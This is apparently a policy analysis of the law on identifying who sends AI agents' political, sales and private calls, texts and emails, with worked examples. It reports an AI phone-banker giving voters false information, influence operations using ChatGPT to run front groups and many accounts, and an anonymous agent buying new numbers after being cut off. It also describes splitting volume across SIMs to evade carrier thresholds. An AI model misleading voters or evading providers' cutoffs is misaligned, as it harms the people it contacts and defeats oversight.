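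Someone who had an AI agent phone her neighbours about a political issue would have a weaker claim to anonymity than someone who handed out leaflets. A ringing phone is harder to ignore than a leaflet, and federal telephone rules require every artificial voice message to name the responsible party, whatever its subject. In 1996 a federal appeals court upheld California's stricter rule that a live person must introduce recorded calls. The Supreme Court has never decided whether a private person can be required to give her name in a single political call.

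It also matters who has to make the disclosure. After Russian interference in the 2016 election, Maryland required large websites, including newspapers', to publish who had bought political advertisements and for how much, and to keep records for state inspectors. In Washington Post v. McManus (2019), a federal appeals court blocked the law from applying to the newspapers that had sued, holding that it failed even exacting scrutiny. Maryland had put the burden on publishers instead of advertisers, which gave publishers a reason to refuse political advertisements. Google had already stopped selling them in the state. The law was also poorly suited to preventing foreign interference, because the Russian operation had relied mainly on unpaid posts.

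A law that made agent platforms publish lists of their political clients would face the same objection. The platforms could expect less sympathy than a newspaper because their software writes the messages. But legislators would take less risk by requiring the campaign to name itself.

### Saying that the speaker is a machine

An AI disclosure is the mildest of these duties because it leaves the speaker anonymous. The teacher's emails could say "written by an AI" without naming her.

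The closest precedent is Riley v. National Federation of the Blind (1988). North Carolina had required professional fundraisers to tell people, before asking for money, how much of what they collected went to charity. The Supreme Court struck that down, but added that a state could require fundraisers to disclose that they were professionals. "I'm an AI" is a similarly short statement about the speaker's status. States can require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information even more easily in advertising, so a roofer whose AI agent posed as "Dave" would have little constitutional defence.

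Requiring an AI label is harder to justify for political messages. In McIntyre the Court defended anonymity partly because an unpopular writer may not want readers to prejudge her argument, and a political speaker could object to an AI label on the same ground. The experiment on policy messages by Gallegos and colleagues could help both sides. If a label hardly changes how persuasive a message is, it barely burdens the speaker, but it also does little to protect readers from manipulation. A state would have a better argument if it relied on people's interest in deciding whether to spend time talking to a machine.

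A badly designed label can also lead a court to strike down a law. In 2024, California restricted deceptive AI-made election material and allowed parody only with a label at least as large as the largest other text in the video. Christopher Kohls, whose mock advertisement imitated Kamala Harris's voice, complained that the label would fill his whole screen. In Kohls v. Bonta, a federal judge blocked most of the law that October but left in place a requirement for a spoken notice in audio-only material. In August 2025, he ruled that the law violated the First Amendment. A one-sentence disclosure at the start of an AI agent's call is much more like that spoken notice than like a label that covers the video.

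### Whose speech it is

The right to speak anonymously covers an AI agent's messages only if they count as somebody's speech. An AI system has no free speech rights under present law, so a person or company must claim them. The legal scholars Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that the First Amendment generally protects AI output, partly because people have a right to receive information and to use tools to create it. The law professor Peter Salib argued in 2024 that it does not, because nobody is communicating when a model produces words that no person chose.

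Courts have barely begun to consider whether the Constitution protects AI output as speech. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, although she let the company rely on its users' right to receive it. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), Justice Amy Coney Barrett had asked whether the Constitution protects a platform's choice about what to show if an AI system makes that choice.

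If Rivera's committee tells an agent to argue for more hospital funding, a court would almost certainly treat the agent's argument as the committee's speech. The committee's claim is weaker if the agent invents an argument that nobody on the staff has seen, though voters may still have a right to hear it. A campaign that defends an agent's words as its own protected speech can hardly deny responsibility for them in a later case.

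### What identity checks would mean for phone customers

A phone identity check could satisfy the First Amendment and still seriously harm privacy. The FCC's 2026 proposal to collect identity details from every new and renewing customer drew objections from civil liberties groups and from organisations that support abuse victims.

Many people lack the documents that an identification rule might require. CDT and EPIC's *Advancing Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), a filing by two digital rights groups, says more than 7 million voting-age citizens have no current government photo ID. EFF's figure of 2.6 million adult citizens with no such ID at all is lower partly because it excludes people whose ID has expired. Neither figure includes undocumented immigrants. How many people would lose service depends on details the FCC hasn't settled. It proposed collecting a government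 identification number, which might be a Social Security number, but also asked about checking copies of ID documents.

Some customers could not supply a second phone number. In 2024, 78 percent of Americans lived in homes with no landline, and someone buying a first or only phone has no other number to give.

The address rule worries groups that work with abuse victims. The FCC asked whether to reject post office boxes and mail-forwarding addresses, and suggested treating a recently created email address as a warning sign. The National Network to End Domestic Violence told the agency that many of its warning signs are ordinary safety practices for people fleeing abuse, Android Authority reported. Many states give such people a substitute address so that an abuser can't find them. The FCC could fix this part of its proposal fairly easily, because it used banks' identity checks as its model,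 and US banking regulators already let banks use the address of the agency that runs a state's substitute-address programme.

The information is harder to protect once phone companies hold it. A breach at T-Mobile in 2021 exposed the Social Security and driver's licence numbers of about 77 million people, according to CDT and EPIC, and in 2024 hackers took call and text records covering nearly all of AT&T's mobile customers. The proposal would also apply to thousands of small companies with less money for security. An activist or a journalist's source might reasonably decide not to get a phone under those conditions. The FCC has recognised the danger of phone records in another context by requiring carriers to leave calls to domestic violence hotlines off customers' bills.

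The groups also doubt that the checks would stop many scams. In the FCC's largest robocall case, the callers used shell companies and aliases to make more than five billion calls in three months, and they could probably have passed the proposed checks. The FCC also asked whether the records could help police investigate organised crime and trafficking, which shows that they would have uses well beyond robocalls. EFF thinks the question reveals that the real aim is to abolish anonymous phones, but that goes too far, since the FCC discusses robocalls at much greater length.

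Five consumer groups took a position in between. National Consumer Law Center's *Reply Comments* (2026) would make the duty depend on the type of service:

| Service | Identity check? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Internet calling | Yes | It makes it cheap to place many calls at once and fake the number |
| Mobile contract paid afterwards | Yes | Carriers usually check these customers' credit already |
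| Prepaid SIM cards sold in bulk | Yes | Criminals use them to send calls and texts from many numbers |
| A prepaid phone from a shop | No | It may be the only service available to someone without documents or an address |
| Traditional landline | No | It is tied to a physical place |

The weakest part of the center's case is its argument about internet calling. The center says these customers don't need anonymous phone service because they have broadband and can use apps such as Signal or WhatsApp. But both apps require a phone number to open an account, and neither can call a landline at a shelter or a court. These customers would also need a prepaid phone, so the exception for shops is essential to the plan.

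These distinctions make sense for AI agents. A platform that runs voice agents for 3,000 businesses uses internet calling and would have to identify itself, while a woman whose AI assistant texts her friends from a prepaid phone would not. Someone could still accumulate prepaid phones a few at a time, so the center wants carriers to look for prepaid accounts that make far more calls than a person or family would.

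### Leaving a name with an intermediary

One compromise is identity escrow, in which a phone company, platform or other intermediary knows who the sender is and reveals the name only under set conditions. The recipient sees a number or a pseudonym.

Americans argued about an early version of identity escrow in 1787, during the debate over ratifying the Constitution. Benjamin Russell, a Boston newspaper editor who favoured ratification, refused to print opponents' articles unless the writers left their names with him, to be "handed to the publick, if required". According to Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion in McIntyre, the opponents protested that this violated the freedom of the press, and supporters of the policy soon retreated. Russell's plan was a poor form of escrow because apparently anyone could ask for the name. Other printers knew who their authors were but protected them. In 1779,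 for example, Isaac Collins of New Jersey refused an order from the upper house of the state legislature to name a satirist.

People still disagree mainly about who can get a phone customer's name and how easily. The National Consumer Law Center wants phone companies to hand over a customer's identity within 24 hours of a traceback request, unless they have a good reason for delay. These requests can come from the phone industry's tracing group as well as from police. CDT and EPIC want police to get the information only through legal process. That may offer little protection, because US investigators can get a name and address with a subpoena, which often needs no judge's approval.

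Civil courts can be stricter about revealing a speaker's identity. In Dendrite v. Doe (2001), a New Jersey court held that a company suing an anonymous internet critic must try to notify the critic and produce evidence for its claim before it can learn the critic's name. Courts in many other states have adopted similar tests.

The two approaches could apply to different messages. A roofer whose agent keeps phoning people who have told it to stop has little reason to expect his identity to stay secret. If the teacher's assistant emails criticism of a mayor, the mayor should have to persuade a judge before learning who sent it. In urgent cases, a provider can also suspend an account while a court considers the request, which stops the messages without revealing the account owner's identity to anyone outside the company.

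Escrow does not remove the constitutional problem. In Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state their major donors' names in confidence. The state had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the forms online. It also collected names from almost every charity but seldom used them to start an investigation, so the rule was not narrowly tailored. A law that collected the names of everyone who uses an AI agent, in case one of them broke the law, would have the same defect. A law limited to bulk senders would be easier to defend.

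### Proving that there is one human

Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed a different compromise in 2024, called personhood credentials. An issuer, perhaps a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential from it. The person can then prove to a website that she holds a valid credential without revealing which one. She has a separate pseudonym on each site, so a site can recognise her when she returns but can't combine its records about her with another site's.

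A town's online forum could use this to allow each resident one agent, and to keep out someone whose agent had posted spam. That would make it harder for a campaign to pose as a thousand local voters. But as with BAID, someone with a complaint couldn't use the credential to find out who is responsible. The credential also doesn't show that a human wrote anything, because the person may have handed it to an agent.

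Holders could also sell or rent their credentials, and one real person could still send a million messages unless each service set a limit. Issuers would gain power over who can take part in online life. If they relied on government documents, they would exclude many of the people who could not pass the FCC's checks. World, a company that issues a similar credential, scans people's eyes instead. That works for people with no papers, but nobody can replace an iris after a data leak. In March 2024, Spain's data protection regulator ordered the company to stop collecting such data there.

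If a US law required a credential for political posts, courts might compare it with Stratton's permit. The credential would address one of the main objections to the permit by preserving anonymity, but people would still need approval before speaking.

### How European law differs

The European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression and private life, but lets governments restrict either when the restriction is lawful and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Judges weigh the interests in each case and do not apply the levels of scrutiny used in American courts.

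European judges have been more willing to let governments collect names. In Breyer v. Germany (2020), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a law that required buyers of prepaid SIM cards to register their name, address and date of birth, because it thought the interference with privacy was fairly limited and German law had enough safeguards. But the court has been careful about releasing names. In 2021, it held in Standard Verlagsgesellschaft v. Austria (No. 3) that Austria had violated a newspaper's freedom of expression by ordering it to identify readers who had posted political comments, because its courts had not properly weighed the readers' interest in anonymity. A European government could therefore probably require the teacher to register her assistant's phone number, but a court would have to weigh her anonymity before giving her name to a politician she had criticised.

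## The rules applied to agents working for a campaign, a company and a private person

Rules on registration, call signing, consent, disclaimers and AI disclosure come from different bodies, and one agent may have to follow several of them. The three US cases below are constructed examples with made-up numbers:

- Rivera's Senate campaign has an AI agent send 40,000 individually written texts, make 5,000 calls in an AI voice and reply to voters on social media.
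- A window company's sales agent calls 3,000 homeowners in an AI voice, then follows up by text and email.
- A tenant's AI assistant texts 30 landlords about apartments, phones the ones who don't answer, and emails 600 state and local officials about a rent bill.

The table assumes that everyone the agents call or text has a mobile phone.

| | Rivera's campaign | Window company | Tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
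| Registration | 10DLC with a political credential, for the texts | 10DLC, for the texts | Probably none if the assistant uses her own mobile number |
| Call signing | The phone company signs for the number | The same | The same |
| Consent under federal law | Express for the calls, none for the texts | Signed and written for the calls; texts must respect the do-not-call registry; none for emails | Express for the calls, none for texts or emails |
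| Name or disclaimer | Name and number in every call; "paid for by" possibly in calls and texts; nothing in free replies | Name and contact details in calls and sales texts; postal address in emails | Name and number in every call; nothing in texts or emails |
| AI disclosure | Only under some state laws | Only under some state laws | Generally none |
| What the recipient learns | The campaign's name from a call, and otherwise whatever the campaign adds | The company's name | Her name from a call, and otherwise her number or email address |
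| Whom an investigator could reach | The committee, through its registration | The company, through its tax number | The tenant, through her phone or email provider |

### The Senate campaign

Campaigns already text voters this way, and their reply rates suggest how much an agent might write. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that 5 to 10 percent of recipients reply, and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. At those rates, Rivera's 40,000 texts would bring 2,000 to 4,000 replies and 200 to 800 long conversations.

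Rivera's agent may have fewer conversations than that. Before Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, a Democratic-aligned group called Defend Our Courts hired a company, Convos, to text more than a million voters. The texts led to more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks, according to Deseret News (2026), or about one for every 100 voters texted. At that rate, Rivera's agent would have about 400 conversations. In either case, the carriers would have approved all the texting on the basis of a few sample texts.

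Whether a campaign's texts need a disclaimer may depend on who writes the opening text. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that a human almost always writes and sends it, and the AI takes over when the voter replies. But Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* describes Convos' agent as sending the "starter texts" itself. If a staff member writes one opening for everybody, the campaign has sent 40,000 nearly identical texts and can hardly argue that they are too different to need a disclaimer. Rivera's agent writes a different opening for each voter, so her campaign could make that argument. Her campaign could also say that the Federal Election Commission (FEC) has never settled whether its 500-message test covers texts.

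The 5,000 calls are a much greater legal risk. The campaign needs each voter's consent to call a mobile with an AI voice. Without it, the campaign would owe $2.5 million to $7.5 million if every voter sued. A voter may have given up the number since consenting, so the campaign should also check the Reassigned Numbers Database, which the Congressional Research Service describes as a way to find out whether a number has changed owners. If calls kept their signatures at the national rate for January 2026, about 2,250 would arrive signed, and none of the signatures would include Rivera's name.

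An agent that talks freely can also say things the campaign never approved. In 2023 an AI phone-banker named Ashley called voters for Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania. Swenson reports in *Congressional candidate's voter outreach tool is latest AI experiment* that Ashley answered questions about Daniels accurately in a test but gave false information when the conversation went off topic. A misinformed voter who heard Rivera's name at the start of a call would know whom to complain to, but an investigator would need the agent's logs to find out how many other voters heard the same mistake.

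The Wisconsin texts included an AI disclosure. One message that Wisconsin Public Radio obtained reads "I'm a virtual assistant standing by to answer your questions". Convos encourages its clients to disclose the use of AI but does not require it.

NPR reports that North Dakota and California require campaigns to tell people in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant. But California's bot law applies only if the sender means to deceive voters about the message's content. Rivera might also argue that federal election law overrides such rules, as it does many state disclaimer rules.

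Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland who sometimes gets five political texts a day, told NPR, "You really can't tell who they're coming from." Disclosing that the sender is an AI would not solve that problem. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) explains that the agents campaigns use also record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. The usual disclosures don't tell voters that the campaign is keeping their answers, so a voter who asks about hospitals may not realize that she is also being surveyed.

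### The window company

Suppose 1,800 of the 3,000 homeowners signed a consent form on the window company's website, and the company bought the other 1,200 numbers from a list broker. The company may call the 1,800 who signed, but it could owe between $600,000 and $1.8 million for calling the others, unless the broker can produce written consent that covers AI-voiced calls from this company.

Federal law does not require consent for the follow-up texts if the homeowners are not on the do-not-call registry, but the carriers expect it. The company could probably skip 10DLC's optional vetting, because even an unvetted business may text 2,000 T-Mobile customers a day, and many of the 3,000 homeowners will use other carriers.

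Email is the easiest channel because the company doesn't need consent and 3,000 emails are too few to make it a bulk sender under Gmail's rules.

A company's agent can call, text and email the same person, but the law treats a refusal differently in each channel. If a homeowner tells the agent to stop calling, the company must stop its sales calls and texts to her. It may still email her, because the email law has its own opt-out. A well-designed agent could easily apply one refusal to all three channels, but no federal rule requires that.

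### The tenant

The tenant is acting for herself, but the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) has no exemption for private individuals. Her assistant needs a landlord's consent before it calls the landlord's mobile in an AI voice. A landlord who advertises a mobile number for enquiries has probably consented. If the assistant called ten landlords who had not, and they sued, she could owe $5,000 to $15,000. The assistant must also start each call by saying that it is calling for her. Few users of such assistants are likely to know this.

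Her 30 texts are well within what carriers consider a normal volume for a private person, although texts to landlords that are businesses technically count as application-to-person (A2P) messages.

The tenant needs no FEC disclaimer for her 600 emails, even though they exceed the 500-message threshold, because she is not a political committee and is writing about a bill. The law on commercial email does not cover her either. The only limit she is likely to meet is Gmail's, which is about 500 messages a day for a personal account, so the assistant would need two days to send them all.

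Officials who receive the emails see her address and whatever name she signs, but not that a machine wrote 600 different letters in a few minutes. Many legislators' offices have treated a personally written letter as a sign that the sender cares enough to make the effort, and they can no longer assume this. A disclosure that AI wrote the letters would help them, but a law requiring one from a private citizen writing to her representatives would face a serious First Amendment challenge.

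### When messages leave the phone network

Many people could not tell whether a message reached them as an ordinary text or over the internet, because RCS, the successor to the ordinary text message, and Apple's iMessage both appear in the phone's standard messaging app. The FCC requires phone companies to block texts from certain numbers that should never send any, but this rule does not cover iMessage, WhatsApp or RCS, according to the Congressional Research Service. The carriers' 10DLC registration and the phone industry's traceback procedure do not cover WhatsApp or iMessage either. It is unsettled whether the consent rule for AI voices applies to a WhatsApp call, which travels over the internet but reaches a person through their mobile number.

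The app companies have their own rules for businesses, and some are stricter than the telecom rules. WhatsApp requires a business to get a customer's permission before messaging them, and to open the conversation with a template approved by Meta, WhatsApp's owner. Once the customer replies, the business can write without a template for 24 hours. If it uses automation, it must offer a way to reach a human. Meta also paused delivery of marketing templates to US numbers in April 2025. The window company would therefore have trouble getting its texts delivered through WhatsApp.

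Rivera's campaign would have even more trouble, because WhatsApp bars candidates, parties and political campaigns from its main business service. Its terms also forbid automated or bulk messages from personal accounts, which would affect the tenant's assistant too. In January 2026 Meta stopped letting AI companies offer general-purpose assistants through the business service, a restriction that European competition authorities have challenged.

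Apple reviews businesses that want to use its Messages for Business service and shows each business's name and logo to customers, but the customer normally has to start the conversation. A business that sends RCS messages has to verify its brand and get the carriers' approval. The recipient then sees a name, a logo and a check mark, which is more than an ordinary text from a ten-digit number shows. On Telegram, accounts created as bots carry a label and cannot message a stranger first, but setting one up takes little more than a phone number.

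These rules apply to accounts that declare themselves as businesses or bots, but an agent can also operate an ordinary personal account. An iMessage account requires only a phone number or an email address. WhatsApp encrypts messages between the two phones and cannot read them, so it looks for suspicious sending patterns and relies on recipients to report abuse. An investigator can ask Meta or Apple what they know about an account, which may be only the number or address behind it. Unlike a call, a message has no chain of providers to question.

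Public social media has the fewest rules for Rivera's agent. Readers can see whom it speaks for if it replies from the campaign's own account, but not if it uses an account called "Ohio Nurse 48". The FEC requires no disclaimer on a free reply. X has a label that links an automated account to the person or organisation running it, and it restricts unsolicited automated replies. But the usual penalty for breaking X's rules is losing the account, which is easy to replace.

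A campaign that pays to deliver its messages may not benefit from that gap. The FEC requires disclaimers on paid internet messages, and businesses commonly pay for each RCS message. A campaign that sent 40,000 RCS messages might therefore need to say who paid for them, even if the agent worded each one differently.

### Splitting the volume among many accounts

Suppose Rivera's campaign buys 80 prepaid SIM cards and has the agent send 500 texts from each. The carriers' rules forbid this, but each card would send only half the daily maximum that carriers consider typical of a private person, so its traffic might not stand out.

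Whether splitting works depends on what a threshold counts:

| Threshold | What it counts | Does splitting help the sender? |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers' figures for a private texter | Texts from one phone number | Yes, until a carrier connects the numbers |
| T-Mobile's daily cap for businesses | Texts under one tax number | Only with another company's tax number |
| Gmail's rule for bulk senders | Emails from one main domain | Yes, with more domains |
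| FEC's test for phone banks | Similar calls within 30 days | No, though different wording may |
| Consent for AI-voiced calls | Every call | No |

Thresholds that count by phone number or domain are weak because a sender can cheaply buy more of either. Thresholds that count by legal person are harder to evade, but a campaign could still send through several consultants' companies.

Software makes it practical to run many accounts. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes a group, probably from China, whose members posed as Americans from various backgrounds on several social networks. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) records requests to ChatGPT for code that would automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms.

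A regulator who reads one account's messages will not see that the account is connected to the others. The company that supplies the accounts might, if the same card paid for them or they all connect from the same server. The company that runs the agent knows that all 40,000 texts came from one customer's instructions.

The arrangement is harder to classify if the campaign instead asks 80 supporters to have their own assistants text 500 voters each. The campaign is still the principal if it supplies the voter list, the instructions and the money. But if the supporters choose the voters and pay for their own assistants, they look more like the volunteers who wrote postcards for Doug Jones. The FEC's lawyers could not tell whose spending those postcards represented.

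### Foreign senders and misleading names

US investigators often need another country's help to trace a call past the gateway provider that let it into the country. The Foreign Robocall Elimination Act, a bill before Congress, would make voice providers post a bond before doing business. The Congressional Research Service suggests that providers and their insurers might then work harder to keep out scam traffic. Regulators could also collect money from the bond, which would help because they have rarely managed to collect from callers. But honest small providers would have to pay for a bond too.

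Foreign senders can avoid sending messages across a border by hiring people in the target country. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described a Russian campaign aimed at Latin America. Its operators had used ChatGPT to help set up the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in the region. They appeared to control the center through an invented person, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. They also hired local people, who apparently did the research in good faith, unaware that they were working for Russians.

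Most of the usual identification rules would have done little to stop the center. If it had registered to send texts, real employees could have answered the phone, received a PIN and vouched for their employer. A disclaimer with the center's name would have been accurate. An AI disclosure would have been irrelevant to much of what it published, because employees had written it themselves. The AI-made material consisted of forged "leaked" documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread widely enough that officials had to deny them.

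The International Burke Institute, another apparent Russian front, listed on its website at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. None of them had heard of the institute, according to the think tank's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. A registrar could have discovered this in a day by emailing the people listed, but most registrars check a tax number and an address instead.

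Domestic groups also mislead voters with names. In 2025, Wisconsin voters received texts and saw advertisements from "Progress 2028" that praised Susan Crawford, a liberal candidate for the state's Supreme Court, as a "progressive champion". Swenson and Bauer (2025) reported that these were actually attacks by a group backed by Elon Musk, who supported her opponent. The disclosure rules worked for the reporters, who could use records to connect the name to the group, but a voter who read only the text would have drawn the wrong conclusion from it, even though the label was accurate.

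An AI agent makes it easier for a group to mislead people with its name. A group called Progress 2028 could have its agent answer every suspicious voter's questions while sounding like a sincere supporter, which a printed advertisement can't do. A rule requiring the agent to name whoever controls the group, as the European Union requires of political advertisements, would help in the Wisconsin case, but it would not have helped against the Social Research Center, because its operators had already invented a person to be in charge.

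### Agents whose owner is unknown

Sometimes an investigator finds an agent still running after the company that owns it has closed. If the window company goes bankrupt in March, having paid for its agent and phone line until June, the agent keeps calling homeowners to offer windows the company can no longer install. The investigator can identify the company from the registration, but it no longer has staff to answer a letter or money to pay a fine.

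In a different case, someone runs an open-weight model on a rented server, pays in cryptocurrency and gives the agent a prepaid SIM card. That person is legally responsible, but there may be no record that names them. If the agent can spend money, it could buy another number when a carrier cuts off the old one.

The investigator can still stop the messages, because the company that supplies the agent's number, email account or server can suspend the service without knowing who the customer is. That is enough for a homeowner who only wants the calls to end, but if the agent has taken her deposit, she also needs to know whom to sue.

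Providers could reduce the number of abandoned agents by asking a person to confirm every few months that each agent should keep running, and suspending any that nobody confirms. This would have stopped the bankrupt company's agent. It would be less effective against the anonymous agent, because its owner could confirm it or tell the agent to do so.

### Where to place the duty

Lawmakers could make any of four parties responsible for identifying who is behind an agent's messages:

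| Who has the duty | What it could do | Main cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone or email network | Check account holders and cut off bad traffic | Identity records on almost everyone with a phone | Clients of an agent platform, and messages sent through other apps |
| Messaging platform | Verify businesses and bulk senders, and connect split accounts | More private control over who may speak | Encrypted content and everything outside its own app |
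| Agent provider | Know its clients, have the agent name them, and keep logs | Expense for small providers, and records of private conversations | Agents that people run themselves |
| Principal | Give its name and answer for what its agent does | Liability for software it may not understand | Anyone who lies or cannot be found |

Networks can act fastest, since a phone company can disconnect a number within minutes. But identifying their customers means collecting information on many people who will never run an agent. At one dollar each, checking the roughly 471 million phone connections in the United States would cost $471 million, and the phone companies would still not know which of a platform's 3,000 clients had placed a call.

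Standard vetting under US texting registration costs $41.50 per client, so an agent provider could check all of those 3,000 clients for about $125,000. The fee is small for the window company but large for the tenant, so the check makes sense only above a certain volume. The threshold should apply to the total that an agent sends for one client across all channels. Rivera's 45,000 texts and calls would then exceed any sensible threshold even if she spread them over 80 numbers, while the tenant's few hundred messages could stay below it.

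The provider also holds the records needed to answer most of the difficult questions in these cases: who gave the agent its instructions, how many voters heard the same false claim, and whether a homeowner had asked the agent to stop. These records also contain whatever voters and customers told the agent in confidence, so a law that required providers to keep them should also limit how long they are kept and who can see them.

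Placing the whole duty on the provider would push dishonest senders toward models they run themselves. The networks and messaging platforms could partly address this by treating anyone who sends in bulk without a recognised provider as the sender, and checking that person directly. The tenant who runs a model on her own laptop and writes to a few hundred people would not have to go through this check.

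The principal should be answerable in every case, since it chose to use the agent and benefits from it. An honest campaign or company can give its name in one sentence. But a fraudster will not comply with the duty to give a name, and a homeowner can't sue a fraudster she can't find, so this duty needs support from the others.

The Social Research Center could probably have registered even under all four together. OpenAI found its clues later, in how the operators used their accounts. They wrote to ChatGPT mainly in Russian and, because OpenAI does not offer its service in Russia, used VPNs to hide their location.
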